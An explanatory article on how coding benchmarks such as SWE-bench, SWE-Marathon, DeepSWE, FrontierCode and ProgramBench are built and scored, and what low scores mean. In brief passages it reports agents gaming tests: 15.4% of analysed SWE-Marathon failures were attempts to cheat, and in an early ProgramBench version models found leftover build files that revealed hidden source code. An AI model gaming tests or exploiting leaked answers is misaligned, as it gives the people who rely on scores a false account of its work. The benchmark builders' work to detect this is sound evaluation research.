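# Coding benchmarks far harder than everyday development, and what a near-zero score means

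## What coding benchmarks measure and how they are scored

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a fixed scoring method. AI companies and independent researchers use benchmarks to compare models and track progress over time. One model's scores on different benchmarks can be hard to reconcile. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, then a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available. It solved 87.6% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real Python software, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model in the series. In May, *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on rebuilding 200 programs without their source code, and it fully rebuilt none.

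Both figures are correct, but a developer might trust the model with any job after seeing only the first, or decide against using it after seeing only the second. The meaning of each figure depends on which tasks were tested and what counted as a success.

### Agents, harnesses and hidden tests

On both benchmarks the model works as an agent. It issues a command, such as opening a file or running a program, then reads the result and chooses the next command, until it submits its work. A language model only produces text, so other software, called the harness (or scaffold in many papers), has to execute the commands, return their output and enforce limits on time and cost.

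Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page documenting the research group's own runs, describes a simple harness of this sort. The prompt gives the model a description of the bug, the code, a list of tools and a budget of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). In each turn, the model takes one action, then sees its output and a reminder of how many tokens remain. The tools are a command line and two ways of editing files. The model has no network access, and Epoch AI deletes the project's change history after the date of the bug report because it contains the human solution.

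A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 scored between 2.7% and 28.3% on a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, depending on the harness. The gap is smaller for newer models but has not closed. Opus 4.7 scored 83% on SWE-bench Verified when Epoch AI ran it, while Anthropic reported 87.6%. Epoch AI also leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its machines, but that is too few to explain the whole difference. The SWE-bench team's February 2026 leaderboard run used the same instructions and harness for every model. That makes the comparison fair, but Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026) notes that it leaves out whatever a better harness would add.

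Grading is automatic. Hidden tests are short pieces of code that run the submission and check whether it behaves correctly. The agent never sees them while it works. Tests can be wrong, so benchmark builders first run them against a reference solution, a program or code change they know to be correct. If the reference solution fails a test, that test cannot grade submissions fairly.

### One task, from bug report to verdict

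SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code. Users file "issues" there to report bugs or request features, and developers respond with "pull requests", which propose changes to the code. To build the benchmark, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests with and without the developers' code change, and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. In each task, the developers' code change is the reference solution and the project's tests are the hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that paid developers had screened for faults.

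One of the tasks that passed this screening concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. In the issue, a user reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because it uses the variable `kern` before giving it a value. The user includes the error message and the few lines of code that trigger the crash. The agent receives this text and the whole SymPy codebase as it was before the fix.

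A sensible agent searches the codebase for `kernS`, runs the user's lines to reproduce the crash, and finds the path through the function that never assigns `kern` a value. It edits the function, runs the lines again, and submits a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and lines to add. The grading software applies the patch to the codebase and runs two groups of tests. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests failed before the developers' repair and passed after it. The deciding test here is a single line that checks that `kernS` turns the user's input into 2x/(x−1). The PASS_TO_PASS tests passed both before and after the repair, and they catch damage to other parts of the library. The median SWE-bench task has 51 PASS_TO_PASS tests.

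The task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes. The patch does not have to resemble the developers' own, since the tests check only the code's behavior.

Jimenez and colleagues also describe a failed attempt that came close. The task came from Sphinx, a tool that generates documentation, which did not properly format the heading "Other Parameters" when a certain setting was on. SWE-Llama, a model the team had trained for such repairs, changed the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. One of the tests, which generates documentation with the setting off, therefore failed. The attempt scored zero, the same as an empty patch.

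### From single verdicts to a percentage

The resolved rate is the share of tasks on which a submission passes every test. It is the main figure on SWE-bench and ProgramBench, and usually what people mean when they say a model "got 88%".

Models generate text partly at random, so the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Researchers describe this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and its average over all tasks is the expected resolved rate for a single run. Anthropic's 87.6% is an average over five such runs.

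Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the formula that most later work uses. Make n attempts at a task, count the c attempts that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success.

Suppose an agent solves a task in 3 of 10 attempts. Then pass@1 is 3/10, or 30%. For pass@3, there are 120 ways to pick three of the ten attempts, and 35 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 35/120, or about 71%. Pass@5 is 92%. Pass@8 is 100%, because only seven attempts failed and any group of eight must include a success. That 100% reflects the small number of attempts more than the agent's ability, which is why Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts per problem to estimate pass@k for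 k up to 100. They also warn against putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gives estimates that are too low on average. In this example, that formula gives 66% for pass@3.

### Can it, how often, and does it help?

People use a benchmark score to judge at least three things: whether the model can ever do the task, how often it succeeds, and how much it would help a person with similar work. A single percentage is rarely enough to judge all of them.

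One failed attempt is weak evidence that a model can't do a task, so testing whether it ever can requires pass@k with a large k. Codex, the OpenAI model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of their problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. On one problem in their paper, each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success. A single attempt at that problem will almost certainly fail, but a hundred attempts will produce at least one correct answer about 39% of the time.

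Pass@1 measures how often a model succeeds, but the average over a benchmark can hide very different patterns. For example, one model might always solve the same half of the tasks and never solve the rest, while another solves every task on about half of its attempts. Both would score 50%. If each model gets ten attempts per task and needs only one to succeed, the first stays at 50% while the second rises to 99.9%. For someone choosing a tool, the first model is easier to plan around because its failures are predictable. The second can solve every task, but someone has to notice when it has failed.

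Pass@k assumes a perfect judge who knows the hidden tests and picks out the one good attempt, but daily work usually has no such judge. Chen and colleagues found that a version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of the problems in one attempt, and 77.5% if any of a hundred attempts counted. When they submitted only the attempt to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. Most of the gain from repeated attempts disappeared when the tests could not be used to choose among them. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, recommend watching the single-attempt score because it is closest to what users of coding tools experience.

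Even the single-attempt score is an imperfect measure of usefulness. Annotators estimated that an experienced engineer would finish about 90% of the repairs in SWE-bench Verified within an hour each, and the screening favoured issues with a clear description and one well-defined solution. Brand and Denain note that most engineers' daily work is messier. Models may also have seen some of the problems in training. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it said that its checks had flagged signs of memorization in some SWE-bench tasks, although the model's lead over its predecessor held when those tasks were excluded. The score can also understate usefulness, because a failed attempt can still save a person time. SWE-Llama's patch would have shown a Sphinx maintainer the right function to change, with only one missing check to add.

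Measuring directly how much AI tools help developers requires trials with people, and the results of these trials conflict. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, cites field experiments in which developers completed 26% more tasks per week with AI tools, and a randomised trial in which the tools made them 19% slower. Those trials used older tools than Opus 4.7, so neither figure applies to it, but they show that a model's effect on a person's work has to be measured separately from its score.

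Both Opus 4.7 results are single-attempt figures, so they measure how often the model succeeds, but on jobs of very different size. In SWE-bench Verified, repairs rated at under 15 minutes change 5 lines of code on average, and those rated at up to an hour change 14. The median program in ProgramBench has 8,635 lines. The ProgramBench score of zero also gives no credit for partly finished programs. In Anthropic's runs on 166 of the ProgramBench tasks, Opus 4.7 passed between 71% and 84% of the hidden tests, depending on how much text it could process.

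### From short functions to whole programs

Early benchmarks were smaller in scale. HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues published with the pass@k formula in 2021, consists of 164 short Python functions, some comparable to simple job-interview questions. The team wrote the problems by hand because their model's training data from GitHub already contained solutions to many published exercises. By 2026, HumanEval is mostly of historical interest. Michels and colleagues consider the early coding benchmarks saturated, meaning the top models all score too high for the benchmarks to distinguish between them.

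Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench because problems that take a few lines to solve don't test much of what software engineering involves. To fix a real bug, a programmer may first have to find it in a large codebase, and the codebases in their sample average 438,000 lines. John Yang, who helped create both SWE-bench and ProgramBench, recalls in Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026) that OpenAI could afford to have people write tests for HumanEval, but his group could not, so it looked for existing tests. The best model of 2023 solved under 2% of the SWE-bench tasks. Scores on SWE-bench Verified are now in the high eighties, so it is near the end of its useful life, and Epoch AI labels it "Flawed".

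Benchmarks then moved to whole projects. Once models could handle most single pull requests, Yang says, the open question was whether they could build a large application. In a repair task, somebody has already chosen the programming language, file layout and main data structures. Earlier benchmarks for writing software from scratch mostly made those choices for the model too. Commit0, from 2024, erased the contents of the functions in 54 Python libraries but left their names and structure for the model to fill in. Yang and colleagues remove the structure as well and test only the finished program, so a model can write its version in any language and organize the code in any way.

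A competent engineer can do nearly every task in SWE-bench Verified in an afternoon, but the hardest tasks in ProgramBench include rebuilding FFmpeg, a video-processing program, which Yang says he could not do from scratch in a month.

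## How benchmark builders make tasks harder than everyday development

Benchmark builders can make programming tasks harder by requiring more code, choosing subjects few programmers know, giving shorter instructions, or holding the code to a higher standard. Most hard benchmarks combine these methods, and a low score means something different for each. Failure on difficulties that developers meet every week directly affects how useful a model is to them, while failure on a task that no employer would give to one person with nobody to ask matters less.

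### The size of an ordinary task

SWE-bench Verified covers the small end of ordinary work, with repairs of a few lines each, while SWE-Bench Pro covers larger changes. Scale AI, a company that sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 actively maintained projects. The average solution changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files, according to the company's announcement (Scale AI, *SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). Developers' notes on a change are often too thin to work from, so human experts expanded them into a problem statement and a list of requirements. Some of the tasks come from start-ups' private code. The public ones come from projects whose licences make AI companies likely to leave them out of training data.

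An ordinary task therefore ranges from a few lines written in under an hour to about a hundred lines across four or five files. Scale AI calls the changes in SWE-Bench Pro substantial, so a hundred lines is closer to a large task than a typical one.

Models now complete most tasks of both sizes. When SWE-Bench Pro launched, the best score was 23.3%, by OpenAI's GPT-5. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro and 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified, according to R&D World (2026). To tell the best models apart, benchmark builders needed harder tasks.

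### More work in each task

The most direct method is to make the job bigger. Proximal Labs released the first version of FrontierSWE in April 2026, with 17 tasks. The second version, released in September, has 34 tasks from a range of technical fields and gives an agent up to 20 hours for each, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*. One task is to rewrite git, the program most developers use to track code changes, in Zig, a newer programming language. Each attempt earns a score from 0 to 100%, and a model's overall score is its average over five attempts at every task, so a model can score 40% without finishing 40% of the tasks.

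In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe 20 tasks by 11 contributors, in a project led from the company Abundant. They estimate that an expert would need 40 to 400 hours for each task, or one to ten working weeks. Agents get 2 to 10 hours. One task is to rewrite Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, in the language Rust. The reference version has about 216,000 lines, roughly two thousand times as many as in the average change in SWE-Bench Pro.

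Every task comes with a reference solution written by a person. Desai and colleagues accepted a task only if that solution passed the hidden tests and an agent that did nothing failed them. They also ran frontier models on each candidate, usually three times, and read the logs to see whether the model had failed or the task was faulty. Another agent searched for ways to pass without doing the work. At launch in June 2026, they tested 13 combinations of model and harness, with five attempts at each task, and none resolved more than 30%.

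Their analysis of failed attempts gives some idea of how length makes a task hard. GPT-5.5 read the logs from about half of the tasks and assigned a main cause to 526 failures:

| Main cause of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The submitted code did not work | 41.6% |
| The agent ran out of time | 31.4% |
| The agent tried to cheat | 15.4% |
| The agent stopped too early | 7.6% |
| The agent checked its work poorly | 4.0% |

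More than half of these failures came from something other than broken code. Agents also got stuck repeating the same command, in one case 877 times in a row. Attempts with longer streaks of repetition passed less often. In Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, the pass rate fell from 41.9% among attempts with the shortest streaks to 3.2% among those with the longest. An agent that is already failing will probably start repeating itself, so the repetition may be as much a symptom of failure as a cause. Using more tokens didn't help much either. When the team ranked attempts at the same task by tokens used, the lowest fifth passed 11.3% of the time and the highest fifth 8.3%.

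Developers also take on projects that last weeks, and some of these tasks resemble real ones. Desai and colleagues include the task of rebuilding Next.js, a popular framework for websites, and cite a Cloudflare blog post on how the company rebuilt it with AI in a week. But the agent works alone and submits once, while a developer on such a project usually delivers it in pieces, and colleagues correct each piece before the next one builds on it.

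Other tasks are hard because of their rules. In one, the agent has to write a decoder for Zstandard, a compression format, using only the published specification. A developer who needed to read Zstandard files would install the existing library, which the task forbids. ProgramBench similarly makes its tasks harder by not letting the agent see the source code.

*SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up from Mercor, a company that supplies expert-made data to AI developers. It shows more clearly which parts of a large job are hard. Eight models received the specifications of 12 business applications, such as the appointment scheduler Calendly and the online-shop platform Shopify, and each started from an empty folder. Experts wrote the specifications, tests and reference solutions, and the team accepted a task only after its reference solution scored 100% in three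 separate gradings. In the August 2026 results, the leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 74%. That average includes credit for partly working applications, so it can't be compared with the 30% on SWE-Marathon.

Across all the models, the applications passed 79% of the tests for logging in but 50% of those for handling simultaneous requests and 43% of those involving time. In 22 of the 24 Shopify copies, two customers could buy the last item in stock at the same moment and both receive a confirmation. In 18 of the 24 Calendly copies, the program offered appointments during the hour skipped when the clocks go forward.

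These are everyday problems for anyone who builds a shop or a booking system. Chauhan and colleagues point out that a mature codebase has usually solved them already, so an agent that only repairs existing code doesn't have to. A larger task can therefore expose ordinary difficulties that smaller benchmarks miss. The averages by category are better evidence for this than the article's comparison of each application's best-scoring and worst-scoring groups of tests, which would show a gap even if the failures were spread at random.

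### Subjects that few programmers know

Some of the longest tasks also require specialist knowledge. In FrontierSWE, an agent may have to decode speech from recordings of the brain's magnetic field or train a model that forecasts the weather. One SWE-Marathon task is to match the protein networks of flies and humans, and another is to speed up a calculation from AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts protein structures. In a third, the agent has ten hours to train a small language model until its score on an instruction-following test rises from about 26% to at least 45%.

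Whether this difficulty is ordinary depends on the developer. Prime Intellect, an AI company that helped design one FrontierSWE task, chose the job of making part of an IBM language model run faster. An engineer who tunes AI models for a living does similar work all the time, but someone who builds websites may never do it and would learn little from a model's failure on that task.

Specialist tasks also make human time a less reliable guide to difficulty. SWE-Marathon's time estimates assume an expert, but most programmers would first have to spend weeks learning the subject. A model may know the subject but struggle to carry out the task. For example, it has probably read more about weather forecasting than most programmers have, but it can still lose hours to a training run that goes wrong.

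In several of these tasks, the builder also sets the threshold for passing. For example, the AlphaFold calculation must finish within 10,400 microseconds on a particular chip. A lower limit would make the task harder without changing its subject or the kind of work.

### Shorter instructions for more code

Datacurve, a start-up that sells coding data to AI developers, took a different approach with DeepSWE in May 2026. Its 113 tasks are new features and fixes for 91 open-source projects. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch, so no model could have seen the solutions in training. Epoch AI notes that agents work on them without internet access. The tests, also written by hand, check only how the software behaves.

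The technology site VentureBeat reports that a reference solution in DeepSWE adds 668 lines across 7 files on average, compared with 120 lines across 5 files in SWE-Bench Pro. DeepSWE's instructions are less than half as long, at 2,158 characters compared with 4,614. DeepSWE therefore gives an agent about 3 characters of instruction for every line of the solution, compared with about 38 in SWE-Bench Pro.

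One example on Datacurve's launch page, *DeepSWE*, concerns etree, a library for handling XML, a common format for structured data. The agent has to add functions that compare two XML documents, record the differences, apply or reverse them, and merge separate edits. It can read the existing code to learn much of what the prompt leaves out, such as how the library names its functions and reports errors.

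Developers constantly work from incomplete requests too. A colleague who requests a feature rarely lists every file to change, and a good programmer fills the gaps by reading the code. The main difference is that the programmer can ask the colleague what they meant when a request has two reasonable readings. The style of testing probably also explains some of the shorter prompts. A fair prompt has to state a function's name if hidden tests call it by name, but not if the tests only check the program's behaviour.

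The extra code did not make DeepSWE harder for every model. GPT-5.5 led at launch with 70%, higher than the 58.6% OpenAI had reported for it on SWE-Bench Pro. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored 39% on SWE-Bench Pro but zero on DeepSWE.

Faulty grading may explain part of GPT-5.5's surprising result. Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and had a language model judge whether the agents' solutions were correct. By the model's judgments, SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions, and DeepSWE's rejected 1.1%. The sample was small, and Datacurve was comparing a competitor's benchmark with its own. If the finding holds, though, mistaken tests can lower a strong model's score more than requiring 550 extra lines of code does.

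The failures on DeepSWE also suggest that short prompts weren't always the obstacle. Claude models more often missed a requirement stated in the prompt. In about two thirds of these cases, the prompt listed parallel behaviours and the model implemented only one, a mistake reviewers also catch in human work. For instance, Claude Opus 4.7 added a feature to one version of a component but not to the other version, which runs tasks in the background.

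In June, Datacurve changed how it runs and grades the tasks. According to *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), scores and model rankings stayed close to the originals. The highest score from Datacurve's own runs in LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* is 74.1%, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. In October, Meta reported 79.0% from its own run of Muse Wonder Full. DeepSWE's scores already ranged from zero to 70% at launch, so the benchmark could distinguish between models, unlike one on which every model scores zero.

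### Code that a maintainer would accept

Code that works can still have faults that a project's maintainers look for before they merge it into the project. It may ignore the project's conventions, change files unrelated to the problem, or make it easy for the next person who edits it to introduce a bug.

Cognition built FrontierCode around that decision and released it in June 2026. It sells a coding agent, Devin, and trains its own software engineering models, according to its *Research* page, so it has a stake in how people measure them. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each. The prompts are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and the solutions are smaller than DeepSWE's.

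For each task, the maintainer wrote a list of criteria. Tests check behaviour, other automatic checks cover formatting and how much code the agent changed, and a language model judges readability and style. The agent's own tests must fail on the old code, which shows that they detect the problem. Some criteria are "blockers", which means the maintainer would not merge a change that violates them, and an attempt that violates any blocker scores zero.

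Task writers also had to test their own criteria. They tried to pass with a deliberately lazy solution, then wrote a valid solution that differed from the reference to see whether the criteria would wrongly reject it. A Cognition researcher reviewed every task.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50, which Cognition calls Diamond. Because each tier contains the next, subtraction puts its score at about 87% on the easiest 50 and about 55% on the middle 50. Maintainers judged all 150 tasks by the same kind of standard, so a demand for good code can't by itself explain the 13.4%. Much of the low score comes from grouping the hardest tasks together.

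Later results don't continue the Diamond series. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, results for the next version cover only the two larger sets. Cognition's public leaderboard now uses version 2.0.

Senior SWE-Bench, from Snorkel AI, isolates the effect of quality better because it scores the same attempts with and without a quality standard. The basic solve rate counts solutions that work. The "tasteful" solve rate also takes in a judge's rating of the code and the design preferences written into each task. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, gives these results for July 2026, from which the last column follows:

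| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate | Tasteful as a share of basic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% | 44% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first of the four on the basic rate, which only requires the code to work, and last on the tasteful rate, which also requires it to be good. Both columns cover the same tasks, so the difference comes entirely from the standard. A team that will maintain the code for years should care about the tasteful rate, but the basic rate is a reasonable guide for someone who needs a script for one afternoon.

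### A small task with a strict standard

Lu and colleagues describe a FrontierCode task small enough that its ordinary difficulty can be separated from the rest. The project, a C++ tool called jsonschema, prints warnings from various places in its code, and the agent has to send them all through one new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. The function must add the prefix "warning:" and always write to standard error, the channel programs use for messages about problems. The agent also has to run the project's formatting command and add tests where the existing ones don't cover the change.

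The task needs little code and no specialist knowledge, and its instructions are short but clear. Opus 4.8 still fails it the same way every time. Some warnings span several lines, and the maintainer requires a single call to `LOG_WARNING()` for the whole message, but Opus 4.8 passes only the first line to the function and writes the rest directly to standard error.

The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the program's output would pass. But if a maintainer later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to save warnings in a file, with Opus 4.8's version the first line of each long warning would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen.

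A reviewer could raise that objection on any project, and the instruction to use the function for every warning arguably covers it. Another maintainer might have merged the change anyway, since nothing is broken yet. Either way, the standard is normal in everyday development, and only the penalty is unusual. A code reviewer would point out the leftover lines, and the developer or the agent would probably fix them within minutes. In FrontierCode, nobody replies to the agent, and the attempt scores zero because the criterion is a blocker.

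## ProgramBench: rebuilding whole programs from their behaviour

ProgramBench grades only what the finished program does, so leftover lines like those in the jsonschema task would not lower an agent's score. But the agent has to build the whole program without a list of requirements.

The model is given a program it can run but not read, along with the program's user documentation. It has to write source code and a script that compiles the code into a working program. Hidden tests then run the new program on many inputs and check that it matches the original in the text it prints, any files it creates or changes, and its exit code, a number other software uses to check whether a command succeeded.

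The agent may run the original program as often as it wants, on any input. It may not take the program apart with analysis tools, look for its source code, or submit a script that just calls the original. The file's permissions and the lack of an internet connection block most of these shortcuts. Yang and colleagues compare the agent to a developer who asks a product manager what should happen when a user runs a command with a certain option. Each run shows exactly what the original does, but only for the input the agent chose. Yang told Snorkel AI that ProgramBench therefore tests curiosity, since programming skill can't make up for exploring the original too little.

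### A small task: gron

One of the 200 tasks is to rebuild gron, a small command-line tool that makes JSON easier to search. JSON is a text format for nested data, so a search may find a value without showing where it sits in the structure. gron prints every value on its own line with its full path. In an example from Debian's *gron* manual page, an email address inside a contact record becomes `json.contact.email = "mail@tomnomnom.com";`. The `--ungron` option turns such lines back into JSON.

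An agent would probably begin by reading the documentation and asking the program for its help text. The copy on pkg.go.dev, a site that documents software in the Go language, lists nine options and seven exit codes. That is enough to write a version that handles tidy input, but it leaves many details open. The agent has to settle them by running the program:

- A key such as `first name` contains a space, so it can't simply follow a dot the way `email` does. The agent needs to try a file with odd keys and see how gron writes the path.
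- The help text says that `--no-sort` turns off sorting, but not how gron sorts. In plain alphabetical order, item 10 of a list would come before item 2.
- Exit code 2 means that gron failed to read the input, and 3 means that it failed to form statements. A file with a missing bracket could fall under either.
- Python's standard JSON reader turns the number `1e3` into `1000.0`. If the agent writes its version in Python, it has to check whether the original does the same.
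- `--json` changes the output format and `--ungron` reverses the conversion. The help text doesn't explain what happens when a user combines them.

gron's README does explain one unusual case. If a user deletes the middle item from a list of three and converts the lines back, gron fills the gap with `null` so that the last item keeps its position. A version that closed the gap would look reasonable and still be wrong.

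A model that remembers gron from training still needs to run the program, because versions differ. For example, the help text on pkg.go.dev includes an option, `--values`, that Debian's manual page lacks. A model that recalled one version could build the wrong program if the task used the other.

Once its first version compiles, the agent can run it and the original program on the same files and compare the results. It never learns which inputs the hidden tests use. gron has 224 tests, the fewest in the benchmark, and the best attempt at launch passed 90.2% of them, failing about 22. A forum post, *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, argues that the benchmark's tasks cannot be solved.

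### From open-source project to task

Yang and colleagues took the programs from GitHub. They looked for projects in compiled languages, such as C, C++, Go and Rust, because compiling produces a separate file that runs without the source code. They left out programs that need the internet, such as a chess client that finds opponents online, but kept 18 networking tools that can connect to a server on the same machine.

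Agents then did most of the construction, running Claude Sonnet 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness that gives the model only a command line. The team allowed up to $3 each for compiling the program, writing the tests and removing the source code.

Compiling usually used the most resources. The agent read the project's build instructions, installed whatever was missing and recorded the commands that worked. The compiled program is the reference solution, and its consistent behaviour counts as correct.

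The agent that wrote the tests could read the source code, which the agents taking the benchmark never see. It ran each program on different inputs and turned the results into tests. After each round it measured line coverage, the share of the program's source lines that run during the tests, then wrote more tests to reach the lines that hadn't run. About a fifth of the final tests came from the projects' own test suites.

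Measuring coverage made the agent far more thorough. When the team only asked for a comprehensive set of tests, the agent wrote an average of 28 per program. Six requests on separate topics, such as configuration and help output, produced 52. The method that measured coverage produced a median of 750.

For example, one test for zstd, the compression program, compresses some random data and confirms that the compressed file passes zstd's own integrity check. It then changes one byte in the middle of that file and requires the check to fail. The test uses only commands, files and exit codes, so a version of zstd written in any language could pass it.

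Other tests were too weak at first. For example, one ran a program with `--help` and checked only that the exit code was zero, so almost any program would pass, even one that printed no help. An automatic checker flagged such tests, along with those that accepted either of two answers or searched the output for a very short piece of text. The agent then had to rewrite them. Finally, the team ran every test several times against the original program and discarded any that failed even once, as well as any that a dummy program could pass.

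The last step was to hide the source code. The agent removed anything that revealed how the program worked but kept the usage documentation. In an early version of the benchmark, it deleted the source from the same environment in which it had compiled the program. It often missed caches and leftover build files, and the models being tested found them. The team therefore copied the compiled program into a fresh environment, with a new change history that didn't identify the project. It also supplied files that a model might struggle to create, such as test images and audio.

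This process produced 200 tasks with 248,853 tests. Tasks have a median of 770 tests and a maximum of 14,645. The original programs range from 212 lines of code to 2.7 million. The smallest, pingu, adds a cartoon penguin to the output of a common network command. The originals include 79 command-line utilities for handling text, files or the system and 60 developer tools. The rest include games, databases and six programming languages or command shells. According to *bencalvert04/programbench*, a version of the benchmark for another harness, 107 of the originals are written in Rust.

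### How much the tests check

An agent wrote most of the tests, so their quality needs to be checked. Yang and colleagues compared them with the developers' own tests for 100 of the projects. On average, the generated tests ran 79.7% of the source lines, compared with 56.8% for the developers' tests.

That comparison makes the generated tests look better than they are, because many projects have few tests of their own. The team therefore also looked at 12 projects whose developers maintain a serious set of tests for the program's overall behaviour. In these projects, the developers' tests had a median coverage of 73%, against 67% for the generated tests. The generated tests covered more of the code in six projects and less in the other six, trailing by more than ten percentage points in Doxygen, FFmpeg, lazygit and Typst.

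The tests generated for FFmpeg ran only 47% of its code, so a submission could pass them all and still lack many of FFmpeg's features. Gaps like this make a task easier to pass, so they can't explain the zeros at launch.

A line can count as covered even if the test that runs it never checks the result. The dummy program helps find such tests because it does none of the real work and should fail every test. It passed 18.5% of the tests for an average program without the automatic checker and 3.7% with it. The team then deleted the tests it could still pass.

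The team tried both versions of the tests on four models. The stricter tests lowered pass rates by 20 to 30 percentage points but didn't change the models' ranking. A pass rate depends on how demanding the tests are and which features they check most often, so a pass rate of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of a program works. Yang and colleagues recommend using pass rates only to compare models.

### Nine models, no program fully rebuilt

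At launch, the team ran nine models on all 200 tasks using mini-SWE-agent, with one attempt per task. No model resolved any task. The table also shows the almost-resolved rate (the share of tasks on which a submission passes at least 95% of the tests) and the average share of tests passed. The last two columns cover the tasks the team rated easy and hard. Those ratings depend on the original program's code size and how many outside packages it uses, so the models' results didn't influence them.

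| Model | Almost resolved | Tests passed, all tasks | Tests passed, 28 easy tasks | Tests passed, 29 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.0% | 51.2% | 73.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5% | 52.0% | 73.9% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 48.5% | 67.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 38.3% | 50.9% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 36.6% | 50.9% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.0% | 32.4% | 49.6% | 17.9% |
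| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 30.0% | 41.9% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.0% | 16.9% | 24.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.0% | 15.9% | 21.3% | 11.0% |

The top three models are clearly ahead of the others, but their order depends on the measure. Opus 4.7 has the best almost-resolved rate, Opus 4.6 the best average, and Sonnet 4.6 the best result on the hard tasks. Opus 4.7 almost resolved only one more task than Opus 4.6, six (3.0%) compared with five (2.5%).

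Anthropic's higher pass rates for Opus 4.7 come from its own runs on fewer tasks, so they aren't directly comparable with the 51.2% here.

### From a few failed tests to almost no progress

To show how close the failed attempts came, Yang and colleagues plotted the share of tasks on which each model reached at least a given pass rate. No model reached 100% on any task, and Opus 4.7 reached at least 95% on 3% of tasks. The differences between models are much clearer at lower pass rates.

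Taken together, the nine models' attempts varied widely in how many tests they passed. About 18% of attempts passed no more than 5% of the tests. Above that level, attempts were spread fairly evenly, with a median of 32%, but became rarer towards the top. Fewer than 5% of them passed more than 90% of the tests.

The closest attempts were mostly at small utilities. The best version of go-mod-outdated, which lists the outdated packages in a Go project, passed 98.2% of its 285 tests, failing about five. The best version of pingu passed 96.6%. Larger everyday tools came next. The best version of jq, which searches and edits JSON, passed 89.9%, and the best version of ripgrep, which searches text across many files, passed 79.7%.

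On FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter, no model passed much more than 5% of the tests. FFmpeg converts between a great many audio and video formats, and an agent has to try each one to see how FFmpeg handles it. For PHP, the agent has to rebuild a whole programming language.

Size doesn't fully explain how hard a program is to rebuild. The best attempt at the database program SQLite passed 67% of its tests, while the best at QuickJS, which runs JavaScript, passed 3.6%, even though SQLite rates as harder by code size and outside packages.

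Yang and colleagues found that the order of easy and hard tasks was broadly the same for different models, which suggests that the low scores didn't come mainly from the quirks of particular models. Models averaged 27.7% when the original program was in C or C++, and about 38% when it was in Rust or Go. The team thinks this is because the C and C++ projects are more complex.

### Shorter programs in fewer files

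The agents could organise their code freely, so Yang and colleagues could compare the agents' choices with those of the original developers. They included only attempts that passed at least 75% of the tests, which left 207 attempts across 88 tasks. The comparison therefore gives little information about the programs that the models did worst on.

The models' versions were much shorter than the originals, with a median of 1,173 lines compared with 3,068. They also had fewer files, with a median of three compared with 15, and fewer nested folders. The models wrote far fewer functions, which are named blocks of code. Opus 4.7's versions had a median of 39 functions compared with 133 in the originals, and GPT-5.4's had 9 compared with 88. The models' functions were longer, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro's, which averaged 42 lines compared with 26 in the originals.

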